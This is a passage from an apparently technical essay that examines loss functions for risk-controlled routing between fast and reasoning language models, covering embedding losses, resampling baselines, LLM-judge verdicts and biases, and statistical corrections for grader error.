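This is a weak test of embedding loss. Escalating queries to a more accurate model raises accuracy almost regardless of how the system chooses them. If the fast model solves 80% of the problems and the thinking model 90%, sending a random fifth of them to the thinking model raises the expected accuracy to 82%. A stricter test would compare the system with random escalation at the same rate. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* compares its own method with random mixing and reports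 that the method used 12% to 19% less computation at the same error rate.

The loss could be checked directly on individual answers. If embedding loss tracks errors, it should be much higher on problems that only the thinking model solved than on problems both models solved. This comparison is easy to compute on a mathematics benchmark, but the published accuracy curves don't include it.

The same tolerance also means different things under the two losses. On MATH-500, a tolerance of 0.05 on the 0–1 loss allows the system to miss at most five problems in a hundred that the thinking model would have solved. A tolerance of 0.05 on embedding loss only limits the average distance between two written solutions, and a wrong final number may hardly change that distance.

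With the 0–1 loss, *PAC Reasoning* reports that its system cost $0.78 on the MATH-500 test problems, compared with $1.71 for the thinking model alone, and took 69% less time. These savings depend on how many queries the fast model can keep. When the researchers applied a threshold from MATH-500 to harder competition problems from AIME, the system escalated 98% of them to the thinking model. This kept the loss at zero, but the system used 33% more tokens than the thinking model would have used alone.

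### When the fast answer is better

Relative loss treats the thinking model's answer as perfect. In the Power BI example, suppose the thinking model writes a script that stores the user's password in plain text, while the fast model writes one that logs in safely. If the embedding loss between the two answers is 0.15, the fast model gets a loss of 0.15 even though its script is better. It would get the same loss if the scripts were swapped, because cosine similarity is symmetric. If the uncertainty score is high, the system will replace the safe script with the unsafe one and record a loss of 0.

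This also happens on tasks with answer keys. The table shows results under 0–1 loss for four settings from *PAC Reasoning*, averaged over 100 splits.

| Benchmark | ε | Mean loss | Queries escalated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.050 | 0.031 | 8.8% | 93.7% |
| MATH-500 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 63.3% | 95.5% |
| ZebraLogic | 0.105 | 0.083 | 10.3% | 83.2% |
| ZebraLogic | 0.009 | 0.006 | 66.2% | 88.7% |

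On ZebraLogic, escalating 66% of the puzzles instead of 10% reduced the loss by 7.7 percentage points, which means the thinking model corrected the fast model on 7.7% of all puzzles. Accuracy rose by only 5.5 points, so the 2.2-point difference must come from puzzles that the fast model had solved and the thinking model got wrong. On MATH-500, the same calculation gives about 0.4 points. A loss that only compared the two models' answers would count all these cases as the fast model's errors.

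The 0–1 loss in *PAC Reasoning* is 0 when the fast model is right and the stronger model is wrong, so these cases don't add to the risk, but they don't offset the fast model's errors either. If two models each solve six problems in a hundred that the other misses, they are equally accurate, but the fast model has a risk of 0.06, which exceeds a tolerance of ε = 0.05. CALM's definition of risk consistency lets gains on some texts offset losses on others, but its calibration also replaces every gain with 0 to keep the loss between 0 and 1. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that this is conservative. In one of their examples, the summary generated faster was further from the full model's text than the slower one but closer to the human reference.

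An operator could let the loss run from −1 to 1, so that it also counts the cases where the fast answer is better than the stronger model's. The wider range makes distribution-free bounds looser, and the loss is no longer monotone, because keeping one more fast answer can lower the total. Fixed-sequence testing can handle both problems. However, the operator still has to know which of the two answers is better, and embeddings and match functions cannot determine that without an answer key.

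This problem grows as the fast model improves. If a new version gives better answers than the thinking model, its answers may move further from the reference, which would raise the measured risk. The system would then escalate more queries, even though escalation is less necessary.

### How far the thinking model differs from itself

The thinking model in *PAC Reasoning* chooses its words with some randomness, at a temperature of 0.6. If two users send it the same prompt, they will usually get different texts, and calibration uses only one such text as the reference. The average loss between two independent answers from the thinking model is the resampling baseline:

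b = E[ℓ(f′(x), f(x))],

where f(x) and f′(x) are two separate answers to the same query. If the fast model imitated the thinking model so well that nobody could distinguish their answers, its loss on the answers it gave would be b, not 0.

On Arena-Hard, the fast answers that users received had an average loss of 0.075. If b is also about 0.075 on those prompts, the fast answers were about as close to the reference as a second run of the thinking model would have been. If b is 0.01, the two models gave noticeably different answers. *PAC Reasoning* reports no resampling baseline, so readers can't tell which case holds.

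Some related work makes each model give the same answer to a prompt every time. CALM always outputs the most probable token, and *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* fixes the random seed. This makes the reference reproducible, but for an open-ended prompt it is still one of many answers the model could have given. With another seed, the same fast answer would have a different relative loss.

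Research on the diversity of model outputs gives a rough idea of how large b can be. To show how repetitive models are, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended queries from real users, 50 times per query, at a temperature of 1.0. The average cosine similarity between a model's answers to the same query exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases but exceeded 0.9 in only 44%. In the other 56%, the average embedding loss between two answers from the same model was therefore at least 0.1, which is more than the tolerance of 0.08 used on Arena-Hard. If we take the midpoint of each similarity range the paper reports, the overall average loss is about 0.14.

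Answers from different models were further apart, with an average loss between 0.18 and 0.29 for each pair of models. Some of that difference is style and some is substance. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity between answers to the same prompt that expressed clearly different ideas, using up to 50 prompts from the same collection. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs of answers exceeded 0.8.

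| Pair of answers | Embedding loss |
|---|---|
| To different prompts | 0.89 (median) |
| To the same prompt, with different ideas | 0.28 to 0.30 (median) |
| To the same prompt, from two different models | 0.18 to 0.29 (average) |
| To the same prompt, from one model | about 0.14 (average) |

Answering the same prompt therefore accounts for most of the similarity between two texts, whether or not they agree. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this explains much of the similarity reported in *Artificial Hivemind*. The same argument applies to relative loss, since a fast answer can be close to the reference mainly because both are about the same thing.

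The figures in the table come from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, while *PAC Reasoning* used Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which may have a different scale. The temperature was also higher, and the queries were chosen for being open-ended. The loss of 0.075 on Arena-Hard therefore can't be compared directly with the figures in the table. To interpret it, one would have to compute the same rows with Qwen3-Embedding-4B and the prompts from *PAC Reasoning*.

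The 0–1 loss has a resampling baseline too. If the thinking model solves a given problem with probability p, the chance that its first attempt succeeds and its second fails is p(1 − p). The model's average accuracy on MATH-500 is about 96%. At that accuracy, the average of p(1 − p) over all problems can range from 0, if the model always solves some problems and never solves the others, to 0.96 × 0.04 ≈ 0.038, if every problem is equally hard for it. One of the tolerances that *PAC Reasoning* uses on MATH-500 is 0.03, which a second run of the thinking model would exceed if every problem were equally hard.

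To measure b, the operator runs the thinking model twice on some of the calibration queries and applies the same loss to the two answers. This costs little compared with human grading, although it doubles the cost of the references on those queries. The operator can then report the fast model's loss next to b, or as the excess over b.

Even a loss below b doesn't prove that an answer is good. Suppose the thinking model writes one of two good stories, each half the time, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. Two of its answers are identical half the time and have a loss of 0.4 otherwise, so b is 0.2. A bland story whose vector lies midway between the two would have a loss of only 0.11 against either one, which is lower than the average loss of a second answer from the thinking model.

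### From relative loss to true loss

An operator who knows that the system stays close to the thinking model, and that the thinking model is usually right, would like to conclude that the system is usually right as well. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning*, make this argument with the inequality

ℓ(y, truth) ≤ ℓ(y, f(x)) + ℓ(f(x), truth).

They call the term on the left the total error, and the terms on the right the approximation error and the inherent error. Risk control limits the approximation error to ε on average. If the thinking model's own loss is small, the total error must be small too.

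This is the triangle inequality. The direct distance from the answer to the truth can't be greater than the distance by way of the thinking model's answer. The inequality holds for a 0–1 loss that checks whether two answers are the same, because if y differs from the truth, then y differs from f(x) or f(x) differs from the truth. It fails for some bounded losses, such as cosine distance.

An embedding loss of 0.08 corresponds to an angle of 23.1° between two vectors, since cos 23.1° = 0.92. Suppose the fast answer is 23.1° from the thinking model's answer, which is another 23.1° from the truth in the same direction. The fast answer is then 46.1° from the truth, and its loss is 1 − cos 46.1° = 0.31. If the triangle inequality held for this loss, it would be at most 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16.

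Small angles cause this because cosine distance grows with the square of the angle. Doubling the angle roughly quadruples the loss. A correct bound takes this into account. If the average relative loss is at most ε and the thinking model's own average loss is η, the average true loss is at most

(√ε + √η)².

For ε = η = 0.08 this gives 0.32, and for ε = 0.08 and η = 0.02 it gives 0.18 instead of 0.10. An operator could also use the angle itself as the loss, divided by 180° to keep it between 0 and 1. Angles obey the triangle inequality, so the two terms can be added. The tolerance would need a new value, because an embedding loss of 0.08 corresponds to an angular loss of 0.13.

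In their experiments, Yu and colleagues use a 0–1 loss on verifiable tasks and a language model's verdict on open-ended ones, rather than embedding loss. The argument is sound for the verifiable tasks but would need separate support for the open-ended ones.

Even if the inequality holds, using it requires a value for the thinking model's own loss. On MATH-500, the answer key gives this value. A request to write a story has no true answer, and if the operator picks one good story as the reference, an equally good story by the thinking model may be far from it. Yu and colleagues assume that the thinking model's loss is small, which is reasonable for many tasks, but nobody can check this on the tasks where relative loss is most useful.

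### Fidelity as a goal

Yu and colleagues also defend relative loss without appealing to the truth. They argue that routing is meant to make a system cheaper, not to make the thinking model more capable. Users who pay for a thinking model already trust it, so the system should reproduce its behaviour as closely as possible at a lower cost. Reducing the thinking model's own errors is a separate problem, to be addressed in training.

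They also point out that after deployment, the truth is usually unavailable or requires expensive human grading, but the system observes the relative loss whenever it runs both models. Yu and colleagues use this to avoid needing a calibration set. Their system sometimes sends a query to the thinking model at random even though the fast answer looks safe, and compares the two answers. With a truth-based loss, someone would have to grade the answers as they came in. The system weights each observed loss by the inverse of the probability of observing it, and raises the threshold as evidence accumulates that a higher one is safe. If the queries are independent draws from one distribution, the risk stays within the tolerance at every point in time with probability at least 1 − α. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, with a tolerance of 0.08, the system sent 47% of the queries to the thinking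 model and used 78% of the tokens that the thinking model would have needed to answer them all.

The defence works well for a company that already serves a thinking model's answers and wants to cut its costs. Relative loss then limits how much the product changes on average, and the company takes responsibility for the original answers. The defence works less well if the company chose the thinking model without testing it on its own customers' questions. A bound of 0.08 is as easy to certify against a poor reference model as against a good one, so a certificate should name the reference model.

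For open-ended tasks, fidelity to the stronger model's answer is also a stricter goal than the defence requires, because trusting a model means expecting good answers from it, not a particular text. Embedding loss penalizes equally good alternatives, so the system may generate a thinking answer that the customer didn't need.

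## Using a language model's verdict as the loss

An embedding loss doesn't measure which of two answers is better, so it penalizes a fast answer for differing from the thinking model's answer even when the fast one is better. A language model can read both answers and pick the better one. Researchers call a model used this way a judge, and a judge loss is any loss computed from its verdicts. A judge loss needs no answer key, and it can be 0 for an answer that looks nothing like the reference but is just as good.

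### How Arena-Hard is graded

Arena-Hard compares every model with the same baseline model. For each prompt, the judge reads the two models' answers, labelled A and B. Its instructions are to write its own answer first, compare A and B with that answer, correct any mistakes, and consider how helpful, relevant and concise each is. It then gives one of five verdicts: A is significantly better, A is slightly better, tie, B is slightly better, or B is significantly better. Judges can favour an answer because of its position, so the benchmark runs every comparison a second time with the answers swapped. The original 500 prompts therefore produce 1,000 verdicts per model, which Li and colleagues say cost $20.

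A Bradley–Terry model turns the verdicts into a win rate. It gives each language model i a strength sᵢ and assumes that i beats j with probability

exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)).

The strengths that best fit the verdicts determine each model's expected win rate against the baseline. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the verdicts gives a confidence interval.

The original version of Arena-Hard used GPT-4-0314 as the baseline and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) examined version 2.0 in October 2026. By then, the documentation named Gemini 2.5 as the official judge and GPT-4.1 as an alternative, and the baseline for the 500 hard prompts was o3-mini. A strong preference counted as three wins, a slight one as one win and a tie as half a win. Researchers also substitute their own baselines. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025),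 for example, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro. An Arena-Hard score is hard to interpret without the version, judge and baseline.

### Agreement with human rankings

Li and colleagues compared Arena-Hard's ranking of 20 models with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.93. It fell to 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus as the judge and to 0.71 with Llama-3-70B.

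People and judges may agree partly because both like long, neatly formatted answers. To separate style from substance, Li and colleagues later added style to the Bradley–Terry model. The log-odds that model i beats model j become

sᵢ − sⱼ + β·(zᵢ − zⱼ),

where z records an answer's length and its density of headers, bold text and lists, and β is the estimated effect of each feature. The strengths then estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. Li and colleagues made the same correction to human votes on hard English prompts. The corrected Arena-Hard ranking had a correlation of 0.986 with the corrected human ranking, compared with 0.949 for the uncorrected one.

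A more recent test found much lower agreement. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, ranked 22 models on version 2.0, using each in turn as the baseline. They measured agreement by Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau against the human ranking averaged 0.48, so the two rankings agreed on 74% of pairs. In the 2024 test, tau was 0.80, or agreement on 90% of pairs. The two tests used different models, judges and prompts, so judges have not necessarily become worse.

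The baseline mattered at least as much as the judge. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau ranged from 0.32 with o3 as the baseline to 0.58 with Qwen3-32B. But even when the judge compared every pair of models directly, tau was only 0.495, so a better baseline would not close most of the gap.

### From a win rate to a loss

These correlations concern whole models, but risk control requires a loss for each answer, which a win rate doesn't provide. A model has a win rate of 50% if it ties with the baseline on every prompt, or if it wins on half the prompts and loses on the rest. For an operator who wants to avoid answers worse than the baseline's, the risk is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Arena-Hard also gives some prompts more weight than others, since two strong verdicts on a prompt count as six comparisons and two ties count as two.

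A judge model's verdicts on individual prompts can also change between runs while its average score stays nearly the same. Yorke had GPT-4.1 judge the same pairs of answers three times, with the temperature set to 0 to minimise randomness. The average score moved by about one point between runs, but the verdict changed between win, tie and defeat on 21.2% of prompts. Between the first two runs, the verdicts on 56 prompts shifted towards one model and those on 49 shifted towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

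To define a loss for one answer, let v₁ and v₂ be the verdicts in the two orders, on a scale from −2 (the baseline's answer is significantly better) to 2 (the baseline's answer is significantly worse). Let m be their average. There are at least three ways to proceed:

- The defeat loss is 1 if m is below 0, and 0 otherwise.
- The margin loss is max(0, −m)/2, so it increases with the size of the defeat.
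- The rubric loss ignores the baseline. The judge checks the answer against a list of criteria, each worth some points, and the loss is 1 minus the share of the available points that the answer earns.

The table applies all three to made-up verdicts on five prompts of the kinds discussed earlier.

| Prompt | v₁, v₂ | m | Rubric points | Defeat loss | Margin loss | Rubric loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
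| Power BI script | 2, 1 | 1.5 | 9 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Lighthouse story | 1, −1 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Chord progression | 0, −1 | −0.5 | 8 of 10 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Algebra proof | 0, 0 | 0 | 3 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Business strategy | −2, −2 | −2 | 4 of 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Average | | | | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

(With Arena-Hard's weights, the model earns 6.5 wins out of 16, a win rate of 41% before any correction for style.)

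The defeat loss is easy to explain to a customer, and because it is always 0 or 1, the exact binomial bound applies. But it gives the slightly weaker chord progression the same loss as the disastrous business strategy. The chord progression loses only because the judge slightly preferred the other answer in one of the two orders. If the operator counted an average of −0.5 as a tie, the mean defeat loss would halve to 0.20. The margin loss is less sensitive to what counts as a tie, but it assumes that a strong defeat is exactly twice as bad as a slight one.

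Both pairwise losses are 0 for the algebra proof because the baseline's proof fails at the same step. Only the rubric loss shows that the user received a bad proof. The rubric loss is also the same for the chord progression and the story, although the judge slightly preferred the baseline's chords.

### Ties and credit for wins

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page publishes a graded score for each of the original 500 prompts and 72 models, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125. Averaging two five-level verdicts and rescaling the average, m, to (m + 2)/4 produces steps of this size. A designer could use one minus this score as the loss, which gives 0 for a decisive win, 0.5 for a tie and 1 for a decisive defeat. This suits a system that abstains when it is uncertain and is assigned a loss of 0 for doing so, because the loss is then monotone.

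The same loss fails if the system escalates uncertain queries to the baseline model. The baseline's answer ties with itself, so each escalated query has a loss of 0.5. Even a system that escalates everything has a risk of 0.5, so no setting is safe at ε = 0.08. Monotonicity also fails, because keeping a fast answer that decisively beats the baseline lowers the loss on that query from 0.5 to 0. Giving ties a loss of 0, as the defeat and margin losses do, solves both problems.

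Another option is to give credit for wins by not clipping −m/2 at 0. The loss for the Power BI script becomes −0.75, and the average over the five prompts falls from 0.25 to 0.10. Like the earlier loss from −1 to 1, this one isn't monotone and needs fixed-sequence testing. Suppose the fast model is most certain about the chord progression and next most certain about the script. As the threshold rises, the total loss rises from 0 to 0.25 when the system keeps the first answer, then falls to −0.50 when it keeps the second. Giving credit also has a practical drawback, since the user who received the disastrous business strategy gains nothing from another user's excellent script.

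A routing system should also use its own stronger model as the baseline. If it uses Arena-Hard's baseline instead, the stronger model may lose some comparisons, so escalation no longer guarantees a loss of 0. The size of the loss also depends heavily on the baseline. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used o3 as the baseline, it beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so any of those models would have had a defeat loss of at least about 0.67 if it had answered every prompt. Against an old, weak baseline, the same models might have a loss near 0.

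### B-PAC reasoning

Yu and colleagues use a judge loss in B-PAC reasoning, the routing method described earlier that needs no calibration set. The "B" stands for betting. For each candidate threshold, an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the threshold is safe. After each query, the wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(ε − Z),

where λ is the stake and Z is the observed loss, weighted to make up for the queries on which the system never ran the thinking model. If the threshold is too risky, this factor averages less than 1, so the gambler's chance of ever reaching a wealth of 1/α is at most α. Reaching it is therefore evidence that the threshold is safe. The system then picks a threshold by fixed-sequence testing.

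Evidence builds slowly once the system checks only 5% of the fast answers it trusts. At the largest stake the method then allows, a query with no observed loss raises the wealth by about 0.4%, while an observed loss of 0.33 cuts it by 30%. It takes about 93 of the former to make up for one of the latter. (The system avoids much of this delay by checking 70% of these answers during the first 200 queries.)

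The open-ended prompts come from Magpie, a collection of instructions that language models generated. GPT-4o-mini grades each answer separately from 1 to 10 for correctness, helpfulness, clarity and how well it follows the instructions, and returns only the number. If the thinking model's answer scores s(f) and the fast model's answer scores s(y), the loss is

ℓ = √( max(0, s(f) − s(y)) / 9 ),

where 9 is the width of the scale. Ties and wins for the fast answer cost 0, so escalation is always safe and the loss is monotone.

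The square root gives small gaps a disproportionately large loss. A gap of one point gives a loss of 0.33, a gap of four points 0.67 and a gap of nine points 1. Four answers that each fall short by one point therefore add twice as much loss as one answer that falls short by four. An operator who worries about rare disasters would want a loss that weights large gaps more heavily, such as one based on the square of the gap. A tolerance of 0.08 allows one-point gaps on 24% of queries, or nine-point gaps on 8%. It also limits the average shortfall to 0.72 points, since the square root of a number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than the number itself.

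The main experiment used 4,379 prompts from Magpie and 100 from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks with answer keys. The loss on the BIG-Bench Hard prompts was either 0 or 1. With ε = 0.08 and α = 0.1, the system escalated 18.99% of queries, used 41% fewer tokens than the thinking model alone and kept the average loss below 0.08. On Magpie alone, with two other uncertainty scores, it escalated about 23% of queries and had an average loss of 0.055.

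These figures imply that the judge rarely gave the two models' answers different scores. Fast answers made up 77% of the responses, so their average loss was about 0.07. If the scores are whole numbers, any fast answer that scored below the thinking model's had a loss of at least 0.33, so at most 22% of them can have done so. The rest probably tied, because Yu and colleagues had removed prompts on which the fast answer scored higher. The tied answers may have been equally good, but a judge that gives nearly every competent answer an 8 would produce the same result.

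Yu and colleagues started with 6,000 Magpie prompts and filtered out 1,621 (27%). They describe the remaining prompts as those on which the thinking model scored higher, but that can't be strictly true, since every fast answer would then have a loss of at least 0.33. They must have kept ties, as their discussion of the loss also suggests. The fast model therefore apparently scored higher on about a quarter of the original prompts. Those prompts would have added nothing to the loss, so removing them didn't make the risk look lower, but it did exclude the cases in which escalation would have replaced an answer with a lower-scoring one. A deployed system can't apply this filter, because it would have to run both models and the judge on every query first.

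Yu and colleagues point out that random errors in the loss don't harm the guarantee if they average to zero. But errors in the judge's scores may not average out, because clipping sets negative gaps to zero but keeps positive ones. Suppose two answers are equally good and the judge gives each a 7 or an 8 at random. A quarter of the time, the thinking model's answer gets the 8 and the fast model's gets the 7, for a loss of 0.33. The expected loss is then 0.083, so a fast model as good as the thinking model would fail at ε = 0.08.

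### Order, length, style and self-preference

Some errors are systematic. In Yorke's experiment, 29.5% of averages were exactly 0.5 or −0.5, which is possible only if the judge gave different verdicts in the two orders. Some of these differences are random, however. Averaging the orders makes a comparison fairer but can hide defeats. A judge that always chose the first answer would give each answer in a pair one win and one defeat. Every comparison would average to a tie, so the defeat and margin losses would be 0 for any answer, no matter how bad.

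The judge's instructions affect the number of ties too. When Yorke shortened the instructions and asked for a verdict without reasoning, the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. If a tie counts as a loss of 0, such a change would probably lower the measured risk without improving any answer. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge moved the average score by only 0.18 points but changed the outcome on 38.3% of prompts.

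Judges also favor longer answers. When Li and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to answer in more detail, its Arena-Hard score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the detailed version scored lower than the ordinary one, 39.8 against 41.7. But style control corrects a model's overall score by estimating the effect of style across many comparisons. A per-answer loss requires knowing which verdicts were wrong, and style control doesn't identify them. In a routing system, the problem could affect every query. If the thinking model usually writes longer answers than the fast one, a preference for length raises the fast model's loss even when the extra text is useless.

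In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested how LLM judges weigh style against facts. They took a high-scoring model's Arena-Hard answers, applied one kind of change at a time to all of them, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the results.

| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| More repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
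| Rewritten in a sarcastic tone | 96% |

An assistant that gets an important fact wrong in every answer would thus score far better than an accurate but sarcastic one. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since one wrong fact may matter little in a long answer and compressed text can be hard to follow. Still, few people asking for help with a script would accept a false statement for the sake of a pleasant tone.

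In another test, Feuer and colleagues asked four judges to rate style, correctness and other qualities alongside an overall verdict. Across models, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. The judges gave all the ratings together, so the style rating may have followed the overall impression, and the correlation doesn't prove that style determined the verdicts.

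One of Yorke's prompts was a programming problem with three worked examples, so Yorke could run both models' code. One program passed all three examples and the other failed all three, yet in one run GPT-4.1 judged the failing program the decisive winner. Repeating the same comparison reversed the verdict. Answers with no relevant content have also scored highly on benchmarks that use LLM judges.

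Judges may also favour models from their own family. Li and colleagues found that, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, OpenAI's models ranked slightly higher than in human votes and Anthropic's ranked lower. Combining GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts with those of Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced the bias and raised the rank correlation with human votes from 0.93 to 0.965. For a judge loss, this bias matters most when the judge is related to only one of the two models it compares. In the B-PAC experiments, both models belonged to the Qwen3 family and the judge came from OpenAI, so self-preference is unlikely to have favoured either model.

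### Grading against a rubric

Defenders of judges can reply that many of these failures come from vague questions. A judge asked "Which answer is better?" has to decide how much tone and length should count, but it has much less room to do so when asked "Does the script keep the password out of the code?" A judge that checks one answer at a time also can't favour an answer because it was shown first.

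HealthBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, grades answers to health questions in this way. A model labels each criterion on a list as "met" or "not met" by the answer, and physicians have done the same for a large sample. The original grader was GPT-4.1. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B as the grader on 29,511 decisions, each labeled by two to five physicians. It measured agreement with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.5 for guessing when both labels are equally common. Gemma scored 0.698 against the physicians' labels, and the physicians scored 0.672 against one another's.

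The grader matched the physicians about as well as they matched each other, but neither figure is high. Reasonable experts often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, even when the criterion is fairly specific. Agreement was higher on *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese clinical cases with similar grading. Across 82,500 decisions, its automated judge had a macro F1 of 0.844 against one group of physicians and 0.808 against another.

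A single mistake also changes the loss less in a rubric. With ten criteria of equal weight, one wrong decision changes the loss by 0.1, whereas a wrong pairwise verdict can change the defeat loss from 0 to 1. Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out within an answer, but consistent leniency doesn't. *MeditronFO* found that Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a particular conversation. The difference varied with the type of criterion, so no single adjustment could make the two graders' scores comparable. An operator who changes the grader after calibration therefore needs to calibrate again.

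Rubrics share the drawbacks of the checklists discussed earlier. A rubric that deducts points for dangerous advice can also produce a score below 0, and so a loss above 1, which the operator has to clip to 1 or rescale.

Like any loss that counts the stronger model's own mistakes, the rubric loss may leave a routing system with no safe setting. The operator can instead define the loss as the amount by which the fast answer's rubric score falls below the stronger model's, or 0 if it doesn't. Escalation is then safe again, but a fast answer that misses the same criteria as the stronger model's has a loss of 0.

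## How grading errors weaken a risk guarantee

Any automatic loss stands in for another one, the loss that the operator would assign after studying the answer carefully. Call these the measured loss and the true loss. Risk control limits only the average measured loss, and the gap between the two risks depends entirely on the grader's mistakes:

true risk − measured risk = E[true loss − measured loss].

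For a grader that marks each answer good or bad, three numbers determine the gap. Let p be the true share of bad answers, s the share of bad answers that the grader catches, and c the share of good answers that it passes. The grader flags p·s of all answers correctly and (1 − p)(1 − c) by mistake, so

observed rate = p·s + (1 − p)(1 − c).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are bad, and the grader catches 60 of them and never flags a good one (s = 0.6, c = 1). The observed rate is 6%, so when the certified risk is 6%, the true risk is 10%. A larger calibration set doesn't help, because it only narrows the margin around the wrong number. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge with s = 0.7 and c = 0.9 grading 1,000 answers. The usual 95% confidence interval around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except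 at a few accuracy values where the judge's errors canceled out.

### Missed faults and false alarms

False alarms push the observed rate up. If the grader in the example also flags 5% of the good answers, the observed rate becomes 6% + 4.5% = 10.5%, which is close to the true 10% even though the grader is worse. The two kinds of error cancel exactly when the true rate p equals (1 − c)/(2 − s − c), which is 11% for this grader and 25% for the simulated judge. The observed rate is too high when p is below that value and too low when p is above it.

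With a strict tolerance, a grader that raises false alarms will therefore usually make a system too cautious. If c = 0.9, the grader flags a tenth of the answers from a system that makes no mistakes. Unless the uncertainty score happens to predict the false alarms, that system must withhold half of its answers to bring its measured risk down to ε = 0.05, and no threshold will work if the limit applies to the error rate among the answers given. Kotte proves that when a model's error rate μ exceeds a limit ε of this second kind, any valid method must abstain on at least (μ − ε)/(1 − ε) of the queries, even with an ideal uncertainty score. A grader with s = 0.8 and c = 0.9 turns a true error rate of 4% into an apparent 12.8%, so the system must abstain on at least 8% of queries when it need not abstain at all.

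Several experiments that flipped calibration labels at random have found this kind of caution. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), flipping 10% of the labels cut the share of queries answered from 85% to 8.5% and violations of the risk limit from 11% to none. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) flipped the output of a verifier that checks a language model's work. With 20% of the outputs flipped, the system acted on 35% of cases instead of 60%, and its average error rate rose from 19.1% to 21.7%, still below the limit of 30%. *SCOPE* (2026), which lets a judge abstain from comparing two answers, flipped up to 20% of the human preferences used for calibration. The judge abstained more often, and the error rate stayed below the limit of 10% throughout.

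These results are less reassuring than they look, because the experiments could hardly have come out differently. Flipping a share η of the labels at random makes s and c both equal to 1 − η, so the observed rate becomes p + η(1 − 2p), which is higher than p whenever fewer than half of the answers are bad. With 20% of the labels flipped, even a perfect judge would seem to be wrong 20% of the time, and almost no answers could be accepted under a 10% limit.

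Real graders make systematic errors that depend on what they are grading. For example, they may prefer long answers, one of the biases that *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (2022), Einbinder, Bates and colleagues compared several kinds of label error in simulated data with ten classes, aiming for prediction sets that contain the true class 90% of the time (90% coverage). Flipping 5% of the labels at random raised the coverage of the best possible classifier to about 94%. When the errors relabelled the rarest classes as the most common one, coverage fell below its level with clean labels.

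Einbinder and colleagues conclude that correcting for label noise is unnecessary except in pathological cases, but the harmful kind of noise is common in grading. Bad answers are rare in any system worth deploying, and a lenient judge marks them as good.

### Correcting the observed rate

If s and c are known, the formula for the observed rate can be solved for p:

p = (observed rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

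For the lenient grader above, this gives 0.06/0.6 = 0.10, the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges. They estimate s and c from a sample of answers graded by both people and the judge, and their confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in both estimates and in the observed rate.

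In the simulation described earlier, 200 human-graded answers were enough for the new interval to contain the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Lee and colleagues also estimated the win rates of six models from Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but their average width ranged from 0.18 to 0.27, which is too wide to be useful for a tolerance of 0.05.

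Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a certification test by translating the tolerance. For a grader that is better than chance, the true risk is below ε exactly when the observed rate is below

(1 − c) + (s + c − 1)·ε.

With s = 0.6, c = 1 and ε = 0.05, the judge must flag fewer than 3% of the answers. The test lowers this limit to allow for chance in both the human sample and the judge's sample. On data about toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe replies, the test kept the rate of false certifications at about the intended 5%. It certified good models more often than a test on the human grades alone, but only when the judge was accurate. With few human grades, the 5% rate is approximate because the theorem includes error terms that disappear only as the samples grow, although Feng and colleagues describe the guarantee as valid for finite samples.

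The correction becomes unstable when s + c − 1 is small. This quantity, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags good and bad answers equally often. An error of 0.01 in the observed rate becomes an error of 0.017 in p if J = 0.6, and 0.10 if J = 0.1. The formula can also return a negative rate, for example when a grader with c = 0.9 flags 8% of the answers.

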